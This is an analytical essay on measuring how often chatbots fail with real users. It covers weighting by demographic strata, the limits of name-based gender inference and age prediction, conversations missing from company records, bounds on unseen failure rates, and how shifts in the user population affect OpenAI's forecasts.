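Within each stratum, the sampled users must fail at about the same rate as those outside the sample. Every stratum must also contain someone, since no weight can turn zero people into a tenth of the population (people with no records at all are an extreme case). And the population shares must be right. If the last two conditions hold, the bias that remains after post-stratification is

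Σ P_s · (failure rate of sampled users in s − failure rate of all users in s).

Weights can increase the error if the assumption about failure rates within strata is wrong. Suppose the 200 older people in the example were lonelier than most people their age, and the true failure rate for older users is 1.8%, not 3%. The true overall rate is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 1.8% = 1.4%, the same as the raw figure. The sample included too few older people, but those it included had too high a failure rate, and the two errors happened to cancel out. Weighting corrects only the first error, so it moves the estimate from the correct 1.4% to 2.0%.

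More often, weighting doesn't correct the error. Suppose that lonely people make up 10% of users in every age group and country, and that the chatbot fails with 11% of them and 1% of everyone else. The true failure rate is 2.0%. If lonely people are half as likely as others to let the company use their conversations, they make up only 5.3% of the sample, and the measured rate is 1.5%. That rate is the same in every age group and country, so weighting by age and country doesn't change it, however finely the company divides them. Illness could have the same effect, and a company may have no lawful way to record which users are ill.

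Length of use is easier to handle because the company knows when each account was created, and it is also likely to matter. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. Two samples with the same mix of ages and countries could therefore differ widely in how much experience their users have with the chatbot. A developer who tests mostly on new accounts should stratify by account age, perhaps before adding a demographic trait that is less closely linked to failures.

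Feedback buttons create a harder problem, because a person's decision to press one depends on the reply. If people press a button after 10% of bad replies and 1% of good ones, and 2% of all replies are bad, then bad replies make up 17% of the feedback. Weighting by topic does not help if people behave this way on every topic. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) therefore first models how interactions end up in the feedback, then makes the usual adjustment. Such a model needs evidence about how often people stay silent after good and bad replies, which the feedback does not contain.

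Reweighting simulated users also requires assuming that they vary in the way real people do. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared people's answers to a European survey with those of language models that had been given descriptions of the same people. The descriptions explained 19% of the variation in the human answers, but 70% in the answers from Google's Gemini and 73% in those from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. After weighting, the figures were 18%, 69% and 73%. A simulated older user may therefore be closer to a stereotype than a real older user is, and a weight of 2.5 would give the stereotype more influence without correcting it.

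### Declared ages and inferred genders

The weights also depend on what companies know about their users, and they often know little. OpenAI bases its public age statistics on the ages people report and excludes anyone who doesn't report one. A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 therefore appears in the youngest adult group and receives an adult's weight. People who don't give their age may also differ from those who do.

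OpenAI infers users' gender from their first names rather than asking for it. It compares the names with lists of names and genders, and accepts a match only if more than 95% of people with that name have the same gender. Lockhart, King and Munsch give the example of Leslie in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (2023). If 77% of Leslies are women, a tool that always picks the more likely gender will mislabel the other 23%. OpenAI's rule avoids that error by excluding every Leslie.

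The exclusions can be large, because OpenAI's 2026 adoption data omits a country only if at least half of its active users have unclassifiable names. If 49% of names in a country are unclassifiable and the rest divide equally between masculine and feminine, the country stays in the data with a reported feminine share of 50%, but the true share of women could in principle be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The trend in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, where feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, calls for the same caution because it also counts only classifiable names.

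Evidence from other name tools suggests that people with East and Southeast Asian names are the most likely to drop out. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three commercial tools on 11,999 marathon runners who had reported their own gender. The best tool, NamSor, was wrong about 4.8% of them. Accepting only predictions with at least 90% confidence reduced the error rate among classified names to 1.1% but left about 21% of the runners unclassified.

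Without that cutoff, NamSor's error rate was 0.4% for European runners and 12.8% for Asian ones.

| Runners' nationality | NamSor's error rate |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 30.0% |
| China | 23.3% |
| South Korea | 10.8% |
| Malaysia | 9.5% |
| Philippines | 8.7% |

Some of these national samples may be small, since the researchers included any country with at least 20 runners. But the pattern has a plausible cause. Sebo and colleagues point out that many Chinese given names are gender-neutral, and that names written with different characters can look identical in the Latin alphabet.

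Careful checking by hand does not remove the imbalance. *Inferring gender from first names* examines a database of cancer researchers in which the gender of 18.1% of authors was undetermined. Of these authors, 45.6% were affiliated with institutions in South Korea, China, Singapore or Taiwan, compared with 3.4% of the others.

Error rates can also differ between men and women. Lockhart and colleagues compared a popular tool's guesses with the self-reported genders of 19,924 social scientists. The overall error rate was 4.6%, but the tool misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. It misgendered 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It also misgendered every non-binary person, because its only possible outputs were "man" and "woman". OpenAI's strict cutoff should prevent many of these errors, but it also excludes more people.

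The name lists may not suit the population. OpenAI's 2025 study used lists that included the US government's annual ranking of baby names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Lockhart and colleagues warn that such reference data almost never describe the people researchers want to classify. Andrea, for example, is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy.

A company that wants to weight by gender can reduce error by treating users of unclassified gender as a separate stratum. It can count these users in its logs and measure how often the chatbot fails with them. If it drops them instead, it assumes that the chatbot fails as often with them as with everyone else, which is doubtful because they may write in different languages.

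### Do demographic weights change the results?

Researchers have applied demographic weights more often to the people who judge chatbots than to the users for whom chatbots fail. Weighting the judges affects what counts as a failure, which changes r(s), while weighting the users changes p(s).

The largest example is HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 language models by the survey company Prolific. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 overlapping groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models and picked the better one. The researchers estimated how each model's appeal varied by age, ethnicity and politics, then combined the groups' results using census shares.

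Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. These differences show that weighting could change a ranking, but they don't show how much the census weights changed this one. If a sample's age groups are already roughly in their census proportions, weighting by age will change the ranking little, even when the groups disagree.

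The census is also a questionable target for reweighting a sample of chatbot users. The Harvard Gazette reports that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages adults sent to ChatGPT in July 2025. A ranking weighted to the census describes what the public would prefer, but weighting it to ChatGPT's traffic would clearly favour young people's preferences.

HUMAINE provides less evidence about safety, since 65% of comparisons on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely reveal differences between models in these areas. Demographic reweighting can't fix this, because it can't add conversations that the participants didn't have.

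People disagree more when they rate safety directly. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed 101,286 ratings that 252 people in the United States and India gave to 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Its multilevel models showed strong interactions between race and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Raking a sample, or weighting it to match separate totals for race and gender, could miss such effects.

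In one of the conversations, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Among the American raters, 36% of 25 White people and 70% of 23 Black people called the conversation unsafe. If the two groups count equally, the combined figure is 53%. In a hypothetical population with four White people for every Black person, it is 43%, so a developer who went by majority opinion would no longer count the reply as a failure. The samples are small, but the example shows how weighting raters to match the general population can outvote the people whom a reply is most likely to hurt.

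Some datasets leave the choice of weights to later users. The *DICES Dataset* (2023), which publishes safety ratings with the raters' demographic groups, reports that 33% of the 36,400 ratings in one part were "unsafe". That figure describes a pool of raters deliberately balanced by race, gender and age, not the American public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has 1,500 participants, including samples recruited to match the British and American censuses, so those samples need less weighting on the matched traits.

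Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether reweighting judges improves an automated classifier. They simulated a population divided equally between people quick to find a tweet offensive and people slow to do so, then trained models on nine labels per tweet, six from the slow group and three from the quick group. Counting each label from the quick group twice restored the balance. The models' predicted probabilities then matched the population's opinions about as well as if the original pool had been representative, but their accuracy at yes-or-no decisions barely changed. For hate speech, which was rarer, reweighting didn't clearly help on the full set of tweets, and chatbot failures are usually far rarer still.

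Surveys that report results with and without weights mostly find small differences. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian survey, the share of respondents who used chatbots was 80.4% before weighting and 80.1% after. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of public preferences in several countries, found that weights changed how certain its results were but did not reverse their direction. In India and South Africa, a small group of less educated respondents received large weights, which widened the margins of error. A preference for safety in China and India was statistically significant without the weights but fell just short of significance with them.

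These studies are weak evidence that a developer can skip the weights, because none of them compares raw and weighted rates of chatbot failure among real users. They measured attitudes and habits that may vary only modestly between the weighted groups. In the example with two age groups, a threefold difference in failure rates was enough for weighting to raise the result by more than 40%. A small change after weighting is also poor evidence that a sample is representative. In the example of lonely users, the weights changed nothing and the estimate was still a quarter too low.

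## Who is missing from the records, and how much can they change the result?

People can be missing from a sample for different reasons, and weighting the sample can't make up for their absence. A company may have filtered them out, often to keep a promise about privacy. It may have recorded them incorrectly, as when a 15-year-old gives an adult's birth date. Or it may have no record of them, as with people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

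### What two OpenAI samples leave out

The ChatGPT traffic used for Deployment Simulation and the sample behind OpenAI Signals have different gaps. The table shows the exclusions listed by Williams et al. and Chatterji et al.

| Group | Deployment Simulation | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| People who opted out of model training | Left out | Left out |
| Enterprise accounts | Left out | Left out |
| Temporary Chats | Left out | Not listed |
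| Conversations with attached files | Left out | Not listed |
| OpenAI employees | Left out | Not listed |
| People who report an age under 18 | Not listed | Left out |
| Deleted conversations | Not listed | Left out |
| Deactivated or banned accounts | Not listed | Left out |

Both samples also leave out Codex and the API, the service other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. A group that is "not listed" may still be missing. For example, OpenAI may have erased deleted conversations before sampling.

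People can also use ChatGPT without logging in. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) left these people out, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Another summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*, describes the study's 1.58 million messages as coming from logged-in adults. Signals covers accounts with a declared adult age, which should exclude anyone without an account. Williams and colleagues mention no such exclusion, so their sample may include logged-out users.

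OpenAI's checks on its forecasts can't reveal these gaps, because Williams and colleagues measured each new model's failure rate after release on traffic with the same exclusions. A forecast could match that rate exactly even if the chatbot failed ten times as often in Temporary Chats.

For most of the filtered groups, OpenAI could at least publish the share of traffic that each filter removes. Counting opted-out messages doesn't require reading them. Outsiders would then know how much traffic is missing and would only have to guess how often the chatbot fails in it.

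### How the filtered conversations might differ

ChatGPT users are in the training data unless they opt out, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that opting out affects only new conversations. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study, found that users who turned off training in the settings at the time also lost their chat history. They could opt out and keep their history by filling in a form, but the link to it was hard to find in a help article. People who opted out despite these obstacles presumably cared more about privacy than most. They may have had more sensitive things to discuss, which would raise their failure rate, or been more careful about what they typed, which would lower it, but the interviews don't establish which.

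Parents can switch off model training on a teenager's linked account. If many do, the teenagers who remain in the training-eligible traffic will disproportionately be those whose parents don't supervise their use.

A Temporary Chat doesn't appear in the user's history, so people may choose one because the subject is embarrassing or dangerous, though there is little direct evidence for this. Six participants in the 2023 interviews expected to be able to opt out of training for a single conversation, as with a browser's incognito mode. One of them liked to try "all kinds of wild things" on ChatGPT and thought such chats should stay out of the training data. These interviews suggest that some people want to keep certain conversations separate, but they are too few to show how many people do so or what they talk about. Temporary Chats may also have a higher failure rate if they start without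 saved memories, because the chatbot then has no record that, for example, a user asking about fasting has had anorexia.

Of the users missing from the records, those with banned accounts are the most likely to have a higher failure rate, because companies ban people for trying to get forbidden replies. Suppose banned users sent only 0.1% of all messages, but the chatbot failed on 2% of those and on 2 in 100,000 of everyone else's. Banned users would then account for about half of all failures. Bans can also distort comparisons over time. If a company samples January's and June's messages in July, it has had six months to ban the people who misused the chatbot in January but only one month to ban those who did so in June, so misuse will appear to have risen even if it hasn't.

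OpenAI acknowledges that Signals probably underrepresents business and technical use. Including more business traffic would probably raise the rates of some failures and lower others. Office workers are less likely to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot during a work task, but more likely to be harmed by an invented figure in a contract. Including conversations with attached files could also raise or lower failure rates, since an attachment may be a routine spreadsheet or a photograph of a rash.

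People who use a model through another company's app may encounter more failures if the app lacks the developer's own safety instructions, as Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest. The developer will often have no conversations from these apps to test on. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on API data unless the business customer opts in.

### People whom no filter names

A family that shares an account appears in the records as one person with an unusual mix of interests. The chatbot may apply a parent's saved memories to a child's question, or answer a 12-year-old as if she were 45. Nobody seems to have measured how often this causes a failure.

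Most regular users also have part of their chat history with other companies. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used AI chatbots at least weekly, and only 43 used just one. A person could discuss an eating disorder with Gemini and then ask ChatGPT for a diet plan. OpenAI's records would contain the request for a diet plan but not the mention of an eating disorder that made the request dangerous.

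Some people use AI without opening a chatbot's own app. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), whose paper is also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They warn that their data leaves out people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp, a search engine or Gemini. Their absence doesn't matter for a claim about ChatGPT's users, but it would for a claim about everyone who uses a particular model.

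In countries where OpenAI doesn't operate, people can still connect through a VPN, which makes them appear to be somewhere else. Chatterji and colleagues infer users' locations from internet addresses and caution that VPNs can make those locations wrong. These users may therefore be recorded as residents of another country. A chatbot that relied on the same location might give someone in crisis a helpline number they can't call, though that is conjecture.

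A developer has no usage records from people who run a downloaded model on their own hardware. Some of them remove the model's safeguards, so the model plausibly fails more often in this group, but download counts don't show how many people use it or what for. People harmed by someone else's conversation with a chatbot are also missing from the records, and harm to them should be counted in the failure rate rather than in the user shares.

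### Minors

About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026. If ChatGPT still had the 800 million weekly users that its chief executive reported in 2025, about one user in eight would be under 18.

Surveys also suggest that American teenagers use chatbots heavily. The Pew Research Center found in autumn 2025 that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, 59% used ChatGPT and about three in ten used a chatbot every day. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

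Signals and OpenAI's adoption figures both leave out teenagers who give their true age and count those who don't as adults, so neither describes teenagers.

#### How age prediction works

In January 2026, OpenAI began to estimate which accounts belong to minors. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and what age they stated. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they discuss. If the estimate is uncertain, the account gets the protections for minors. An adult can remove these protections by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

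The age prediction now has larger consequences because it can determine which version of the chatbot a person uses. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since August OpenAI has been moving everyone who says they are 13 to 17, or whom it predicts to be under 18, to a separate version. This version is not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

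OpenAI's two descriptions give no error rate, although the help page says the system is "not perfect". The Decoder's article reports that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Sherwood News gives the same figure from the same Wall Street Journal report, so it isn't independent confirmation. If the rate applied to all 100 million minors, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults, though it may have improved since then. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which adults are stuck in the version for teenagers, but doesn't say how common it is.

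Both error rates matter. Suppose one account in eight belongs to a minor, the system misses 12% of minors, and it mistakes 5% of adults for minors (an invented figure). Out of 1,000 accounts:

| | Predicted minor | Predicted adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual minors | 110 | 15 | 125 |
| Actual adults | 44 | 831 | 875 |
| Total | 154 | 846 | 1,000 |

More than a quarter of the predicted minors are adults. If a developer used this group as its teenage stratum, it would weight teenagers at 15.4% instead of 12.5%, and its failure rate for teenagers would be based partly on adults. The correction for misclassification described earlier recovers the right share, (0.154 − 0.05)/(0.88 − 0.05) = 12.5%, but only if the developer knows both error rates.

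To measure those rates, the company needs people whose ages it knows. Accounts verified through Persona are a poor sample, because adults who want to leave the teenage version have a reason to verify their age and minors mostly don't. OpenAI also stops predicting the age of an account once it is verified, so it won't detect a child who uses a parent's verified account.

As of December 2025, Anthropic required claude.ai users to be at least 18 and closed accounts that it confirmed belonged to minors. The minors left in its records are therefore the ones it hasn't identified, so it has no group of known teenagers whose conversations it could sample.

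#### Are minors at greater risk?

Chatbots are held to a stricter standard with minors. A romantic roleplay that OpenAI permits for an adult is a failure if the user is 14, so mistaken ages especially distort a measured failure rate. If the system mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, the child gets the adult chatbot, and a grader that relies on the same age label will pass the reply.

The best recent evidence on ChatGPT's behaviour with minors comes from the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media. The institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage version launched. Some protections worked; for example, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. But testers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders without triggering an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen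 mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about cutting herself. Neither that conversation nor conversations of up to an hour on other accounts triggered an alert.

These tests show that one safeguard can fail in the situation it was built for. They don't provide a failure rate for teenagers, because the testers chose the prompts and used accounts with no history. Pew reported in February 2026 that 12% of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Such situations therefore aren't negligible, though few of those conversations will have been about suicide.

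Minors could still have a lower failure rate per message than adults for some kinds of harm. If most of their messages are about homework, they may rarely ask about weapons or fraud. Their rate for emotional reliance seems more likely to be higher than adults', because they are younger and the standard is stricter. Both are guesses until a company publishes rates for a sample of users whose ages it has checked.

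### Estimating the size of a hidden group

To count people who are missing from the logs, researchers can ask a random sample of the public whether they use a chatbot, have an account and gave their real age. But surveys can miss people too: the British survey mentioned above screened 3,270 people to approximate the national population and still included too few Asian people over 55.

Calculating a failure rate per message requires each group's share of messages, but surveys measure its share of users. If 15% of users are missing from the records and each sends half as many messages as other users, they send 0.075/(0.85 + 0.075), or about 8%, of all messages.

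People may also lie about something they aren't supposed to do. A list experiment lets them answer without admitting it directly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have given a chatbot a false age". If the averages are 1.60 and 1.78, about 18% of respondents have given a chatbot a false age. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 1,000 people in each half and a standard deviation of about 1, the 95% interval runs from 9% to 27%.

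Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates a population from the overlap between two incomplete lists. If one list has n₁ people, the other has n₂ and m people are on both, then

N = n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose a company knows of 7 million accounts that belong to minors. Researchers recruit 500 pupils who use the chatbot and, with permission, match them to their accounts. The company had already identified 350 of those accounts as belonging to minors. The estimated total is 7 million × 500/350, or 10 million, so the company has not identified an estimated 3 million minors' accounts.

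The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Pupils who lied to the company may avoid the researchers too. If they were half as likely to take part, about 412 of the 500 would be known minors and the estimate would fall to 8.5 million, which would miss half of the hidden group. Stated age and age prediction can't serve as the two lists, because OpenAI's model uses stated age as one of its signals. The lists must also be accurate. If a quarter of the 7 million accounts belonged to adults, the estimate would be too high.

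### How far can missing users move the failure rate?

Let u be the share of messages from people or conversations outside the records. The overall failure rate is

R = (1 − u) · r_seen + u · r_unseen.

Suppose the chatbot fails on 2 in 100,000 recorded messages, about the rate that Williams and colleagues observed for extremism in GPT-5.1, and that 15% of all messages are missing from the records. If the failure rate is ten times higher among the missing messages, the overall rate is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7 per 100,000.

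If we assume nothing about the unseen messages, the chatbot could fail on none or all of them, so the overall failure rate lies between 1.7 per 100,000 and just over 15%. Statisticians call these worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. The gap between them always equals the unseen share, u, so collecting more recorded conversations can't narrow it. Such bounds can be informative about something common, such as the share of people who use chatbots for work, but they are useless for a failure that happens twice in 100,000 recorded messages, because 15% is thousands of times that rate.

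A developer has to assume a rate for users missing from the records, and can show how the result depends on that assumption. If their rate is k times the recorded one, the rate across all users is the recorded rate multiplied by 1 + u(k − 1), where u is the share of users who are missing.

| Unseen rate compared with recorded rate | 5% unseen | 15% unseen | 30% unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
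| Half | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| Twice | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.9 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 50 times | 6.9 | 16.7 | 31.4 |

(Total failures per 100,000 messages, with a recorded rate of 2.)

Counting the missing users could lower the overall rate by no more than their share of use, but it could raise the rate many times over. Moderate differences between the rates for missing and recorded users hardly matter. If the rate among missing users is double that among recorded users, the overall rate rises by 15%, which is less than the median error of 1.5× in OpenAI's forecasts.

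Developers can also work backwards from a safety limit. If the limit is 5 per 100,000, the rate among unseen users would have to exceed (5 − 1.7)/0.15 = 22 per 100,000, or 11 times the recorded rate, for the overall rate to exceed the limit. People can then argue about whether a rate that high is plausible for the groups in question.

GPT-5.4's self-harm failure rate was 1.3% on difficult prompts and 3.7 per 100,000 in real traffic. If just 1% of the unseen messages were as difficult as those prompts and the rest were ordinary, the unseen rate would be 16.7 per 100,000, about 4.5 times the recorded one. A fairly small concentration of hard cases among Temporary Chats or banned accounts could therefore produce a ratio that large. For the unseen rate to be 50 times the recorded one, about 14% of the unseen messages would have to be that difficult, which is hard to believe of people who merely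 opted out of training.

Treating all missing users alike usually makes the estimate worse. Suppose the unseen 15% of messages consists of 8% from opted-out users, with twice the recorded rate, 4% from undetected minors, with five times the rate, and 3% from Temporary Chats, with ten times the rate. The total is then 1.7 + 0.32 + 0.4 + 0.6, or about 3.0 per 100,000, instead of 4.7. These numbers are all invented, but critics could dispute each one separately, and better data on one group would improve the total.

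Weaker assumptions give a range. A developer might assume that unseen messages are at least as risky as recorded ones, but no riskier than those of the worst recorded group. If the chatbot fails on 12 per 100,000 of that group's messages, the overall failure rate lies between 2.0 and 3.5 per 100,000. The upper limit holds only if some recorded group is at least as vulnerable as the missing people, which is doubtful if those people are suicidal teenagers.

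A modest sample of the unseen conversations would narrow the range of possible results more than any of these assumptions. If a company tested its chatbot on 15,000 randomly chosen unseen messages and found no failures, the 95% upper limit on the unseen failure rate would be about 3/15,000, or 20 per 100,000. With a recorded rate of 2 per 100,000, the overall rate could then be no higher than about 4.7 per 100,000. The company would need to get permission to use the messages, perhaps by paying people who had opted out.

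Outside researchers have shown that people will donate conversations on this scale. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people who were paid to export their ChatGPT histories. People who have opted out of training can presumably still export their histories, minus any conversations they have deleted. But the number of donors matters as well as the number of conversations, because failures may be concentrated among a few people. If researchers found no failures among 1,252 randomly chosen people, they could conclude only that fewer than about 0.24% of such people had encountered one. These donors were also crowdworkers willing to sell their chat histories, while many of the people missing from OpenAI's records are missing because they wanted to keep their conversations private.

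## How quickly does the population change?

A company wants to know how often a new model will fail with next month's users, but even complete user records would cover only past use. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a change over time in who uses a system or what they ask of it.

### New users, new habits and new features

The mix of users can change. If retired people start using a chatbot faster than students do, older people become a larger share of the population even if nobody's habits change. The same users can also start to behave differently, as when a student who signed up for help with algebra begins asking about panic attacks. And a company can add a feature that creates new situations. For example, logs from before a chatbot could send email contain no cases of it sending a private message to the wrong person.

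These changes affect different parts of the failure rate. Let q be the share of messages that arise in situations absent from the old records, and let r_q be the failure rate in those situations. Then

R = (1 − q) · Σ p(s) · r(s) + q · r_q,

where p(s) is each stratum's share of the remaining messages. A new mix of users changes p(s), and a new feature raises q. New habits change r(s), unless the developer has defined the strata by what people ask as well as by who they are, in which case they can change p(s) instead.

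Reweighting old data can correct for a new mix of users with little loss of effective sample size. People aged 65 and over sent 0.9% of ChatGPT's messages in July 2024 and 2.7% in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). A developer with 200,000 messages from the earlier month would have about 1,800 from this group and could count each one three times, which would reduce the effective sample size only to about 193,000. But the weights assume that older people who joined late resemble those who joined early, which is doubtful, since the early ones were probably more comfortable with computers.

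When users' habits change, reweighting works only if the developer has recorded the behaviour that changed. For example, weighting by topic can correct for students asking more health questions, but not for students placing more trust in the answers to the same questions. Reweighting can't account for a new feature, because the old data contain no cases of its use. The developer has to assume a value for r_q or collect new data, as with users missing from the records.

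### How ChatGPT's users have changed

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, about 80% of its weekly users had typically masculine names, according to the Harvard Gazette. By July 2025, 52% of users with classifiable names had typically feminine names. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

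OpenAI updated its Signals statistics on 26 October 2026. The new version covers a million messages a month from adults on individual plans. Its 24 tables don't divide messages by language, but Rijo went through them all and found large changes in most other respects.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
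| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

The 51.8% is a share of messages and the 52% for July 2025 is a share of users, so comparing them doesn't show that women's share has stopped growing. Its growth does seem to have slowed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that use by people with typically feminine names reached approximate parity in 2025, and the October figure is less than two points above parity.

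The population can change faster in individual countries than it does worldwide. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than 10 percentage points within a year in France and Czechia, but did not rise at all in two of eight Southeast Asian countries. Some of the worldwide shift towards older users comes from existing users getting older. OpenAI assigns each message to an age group by the user's age at the time, so someone who was 23 in July 2024 has since moved out of the youngest group, even if they still use ChatGPT.

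A group's share can also fall while its use grows. In the first quarter of 2026, message volume increased in every age group, but the share held by users under 35 fell. A company could therefore give young people less weight in its failure rate even as they encountered more failures.

A change in measurement can look like a change in the population. Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the October release enlarged the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated the earlier months. The 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues had estimated that non-work messages made up 53% of the total in June 2024 and more than 70% a year later. The restated series starts at 48.4% in July 2024 and reaches only 67.8% in September 2026. Joining the two series would make the non-work share appear to have fallen recently, although it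 rose in both. The two series differ by nearly five percentage points in mid-2024, about as much as the restated share has risen every six months since then, on average.

Programming may also have fallen because programmers now work elsewhere. Signals leaves out Codex, which OpenAI thinks is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. This shift would be a real change in the population of ChatGPT users, but if the population is everyone who uses OpenAI's models, it would mean that Signals misses a growing part of what they do.

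Large demographic shifts may barely affect a chatbot's overall failure rate. Suppose the chatbot fails on 4 in 100,000 messages from users aged 18 to 24 and on 2 in 100,000 from everyone else. The decline in young people's share since July 2024 would lower the overall rate only from 2.8 to 2.6 per 100,000. Suppose instead it fails on 20 in 100,000 messages about images and other media and on 2 in 100,000 other messages. The growth of media use would then raise the overall rate from 2.4 to 3.6. A developer should therefore watch small, risky groups more closely than large, ordinary ones.

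### Do people really use ChatGPT more over time?

OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but this evidence of changing habits covers only people who signed up in one autumn. It comes from a 0.1% sample of accounts created from 15 October 2025 onwards, with activity recorded until the end of May 2026. Only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks of that period could have reached six months.

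It also depends on how OpenAI treats people who stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI excludes banned users, people under 18 and anyone who sent no messages in the 28 days after creating an account. It doesn't say whether someone who left after a month is counted as sending zero messages or dropped from the average.

Suppose 100 people each send 10 messages in their first 28 days, and 40 of them have left six months later. If the average covers only those who stayed, a 50% increase in average messages per person means 60 people send 15 each, or 900 in total, which is 10% fewer than the whole group sent at the start. If the average counts those who left as zero, the other 60 send 25 each, or 1,500 in total. A developer who projected next year's traffic from the 50% increase could be wrong even about whether this group's share would grow.

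The finding that users doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried is weaker evidence, because OpenAI counts tasks cumulatively. The total can never fall, and even a person with stable habits adds to it the first time they need a recipe or a translation.

Established users may have changed less. According to a summary of the 2025 study posted on Slashdot, a technology news site, long-term users' daily activity had been flat since June 2025 and almost all recent growth came from new sign-ups. This fits OpenAI's later figure if people use ChatGPT more during their first months and then level off. A company can tell whether users' habits or the mix of users has changed by following a fixed set of accounts, including those that become inactive. If health questions become more common across all traffic but not among these accounts, the increase probably comes from new users.

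### How much did outdated samples harm OpenAI's forecasts?

Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model, provides a rare measurement of how much error an outdated sample adds to a forecast. Williams and colleagues based their GPT-5.4 forecasts on GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, then compared them with GPT-5.4's real replies from 12 to 26 March. The midpoints of those periods are about ten weeks apart, and the earlier period includes the Christmas holidays, when many people have no work or school.

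The researchers compared outdated prefixes with GPT-5.4's own and found that the outdated ones caused less error than the faulty environment did. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×.

An error of 2.5× still matters, since it could be the difference between 4 failures per 100,000 replies and 10. But in the rarest categories, much of the error could be due to chance. The extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000, for example, is based on only two or three failures in about 200,000 conversations. The researchers also note that errors from the prefixes and from the environment can partly cancel out, so fixing only one may make the forecast worse.

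The 2.5× figure is evidence only about samples roughly ten weeks old. Since July 2024, the share of ChatGPT messages related to work has fallen by an average of 0.75 percentage points a month, or less than 2 points in ten weeks. At that rate it would fall 9 points in a year, so a year-old sample could lead to larger errors. Forecasts from WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, were less accurate, but age is only one of the ways WildChat differs from ChatGPT's traffic.

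Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, such as 7 August to 11 November 2025 for GPT-5, to cover more kinds of use and reduce the influence of any one season. They later doubted this choice. When they compared weekly failure rates, the median variation was greater within one model's deployment than between adjacent deployments. If users' conversations change that much while the model stays the same, the latest few weeks should predict the next few better than a three-month average.

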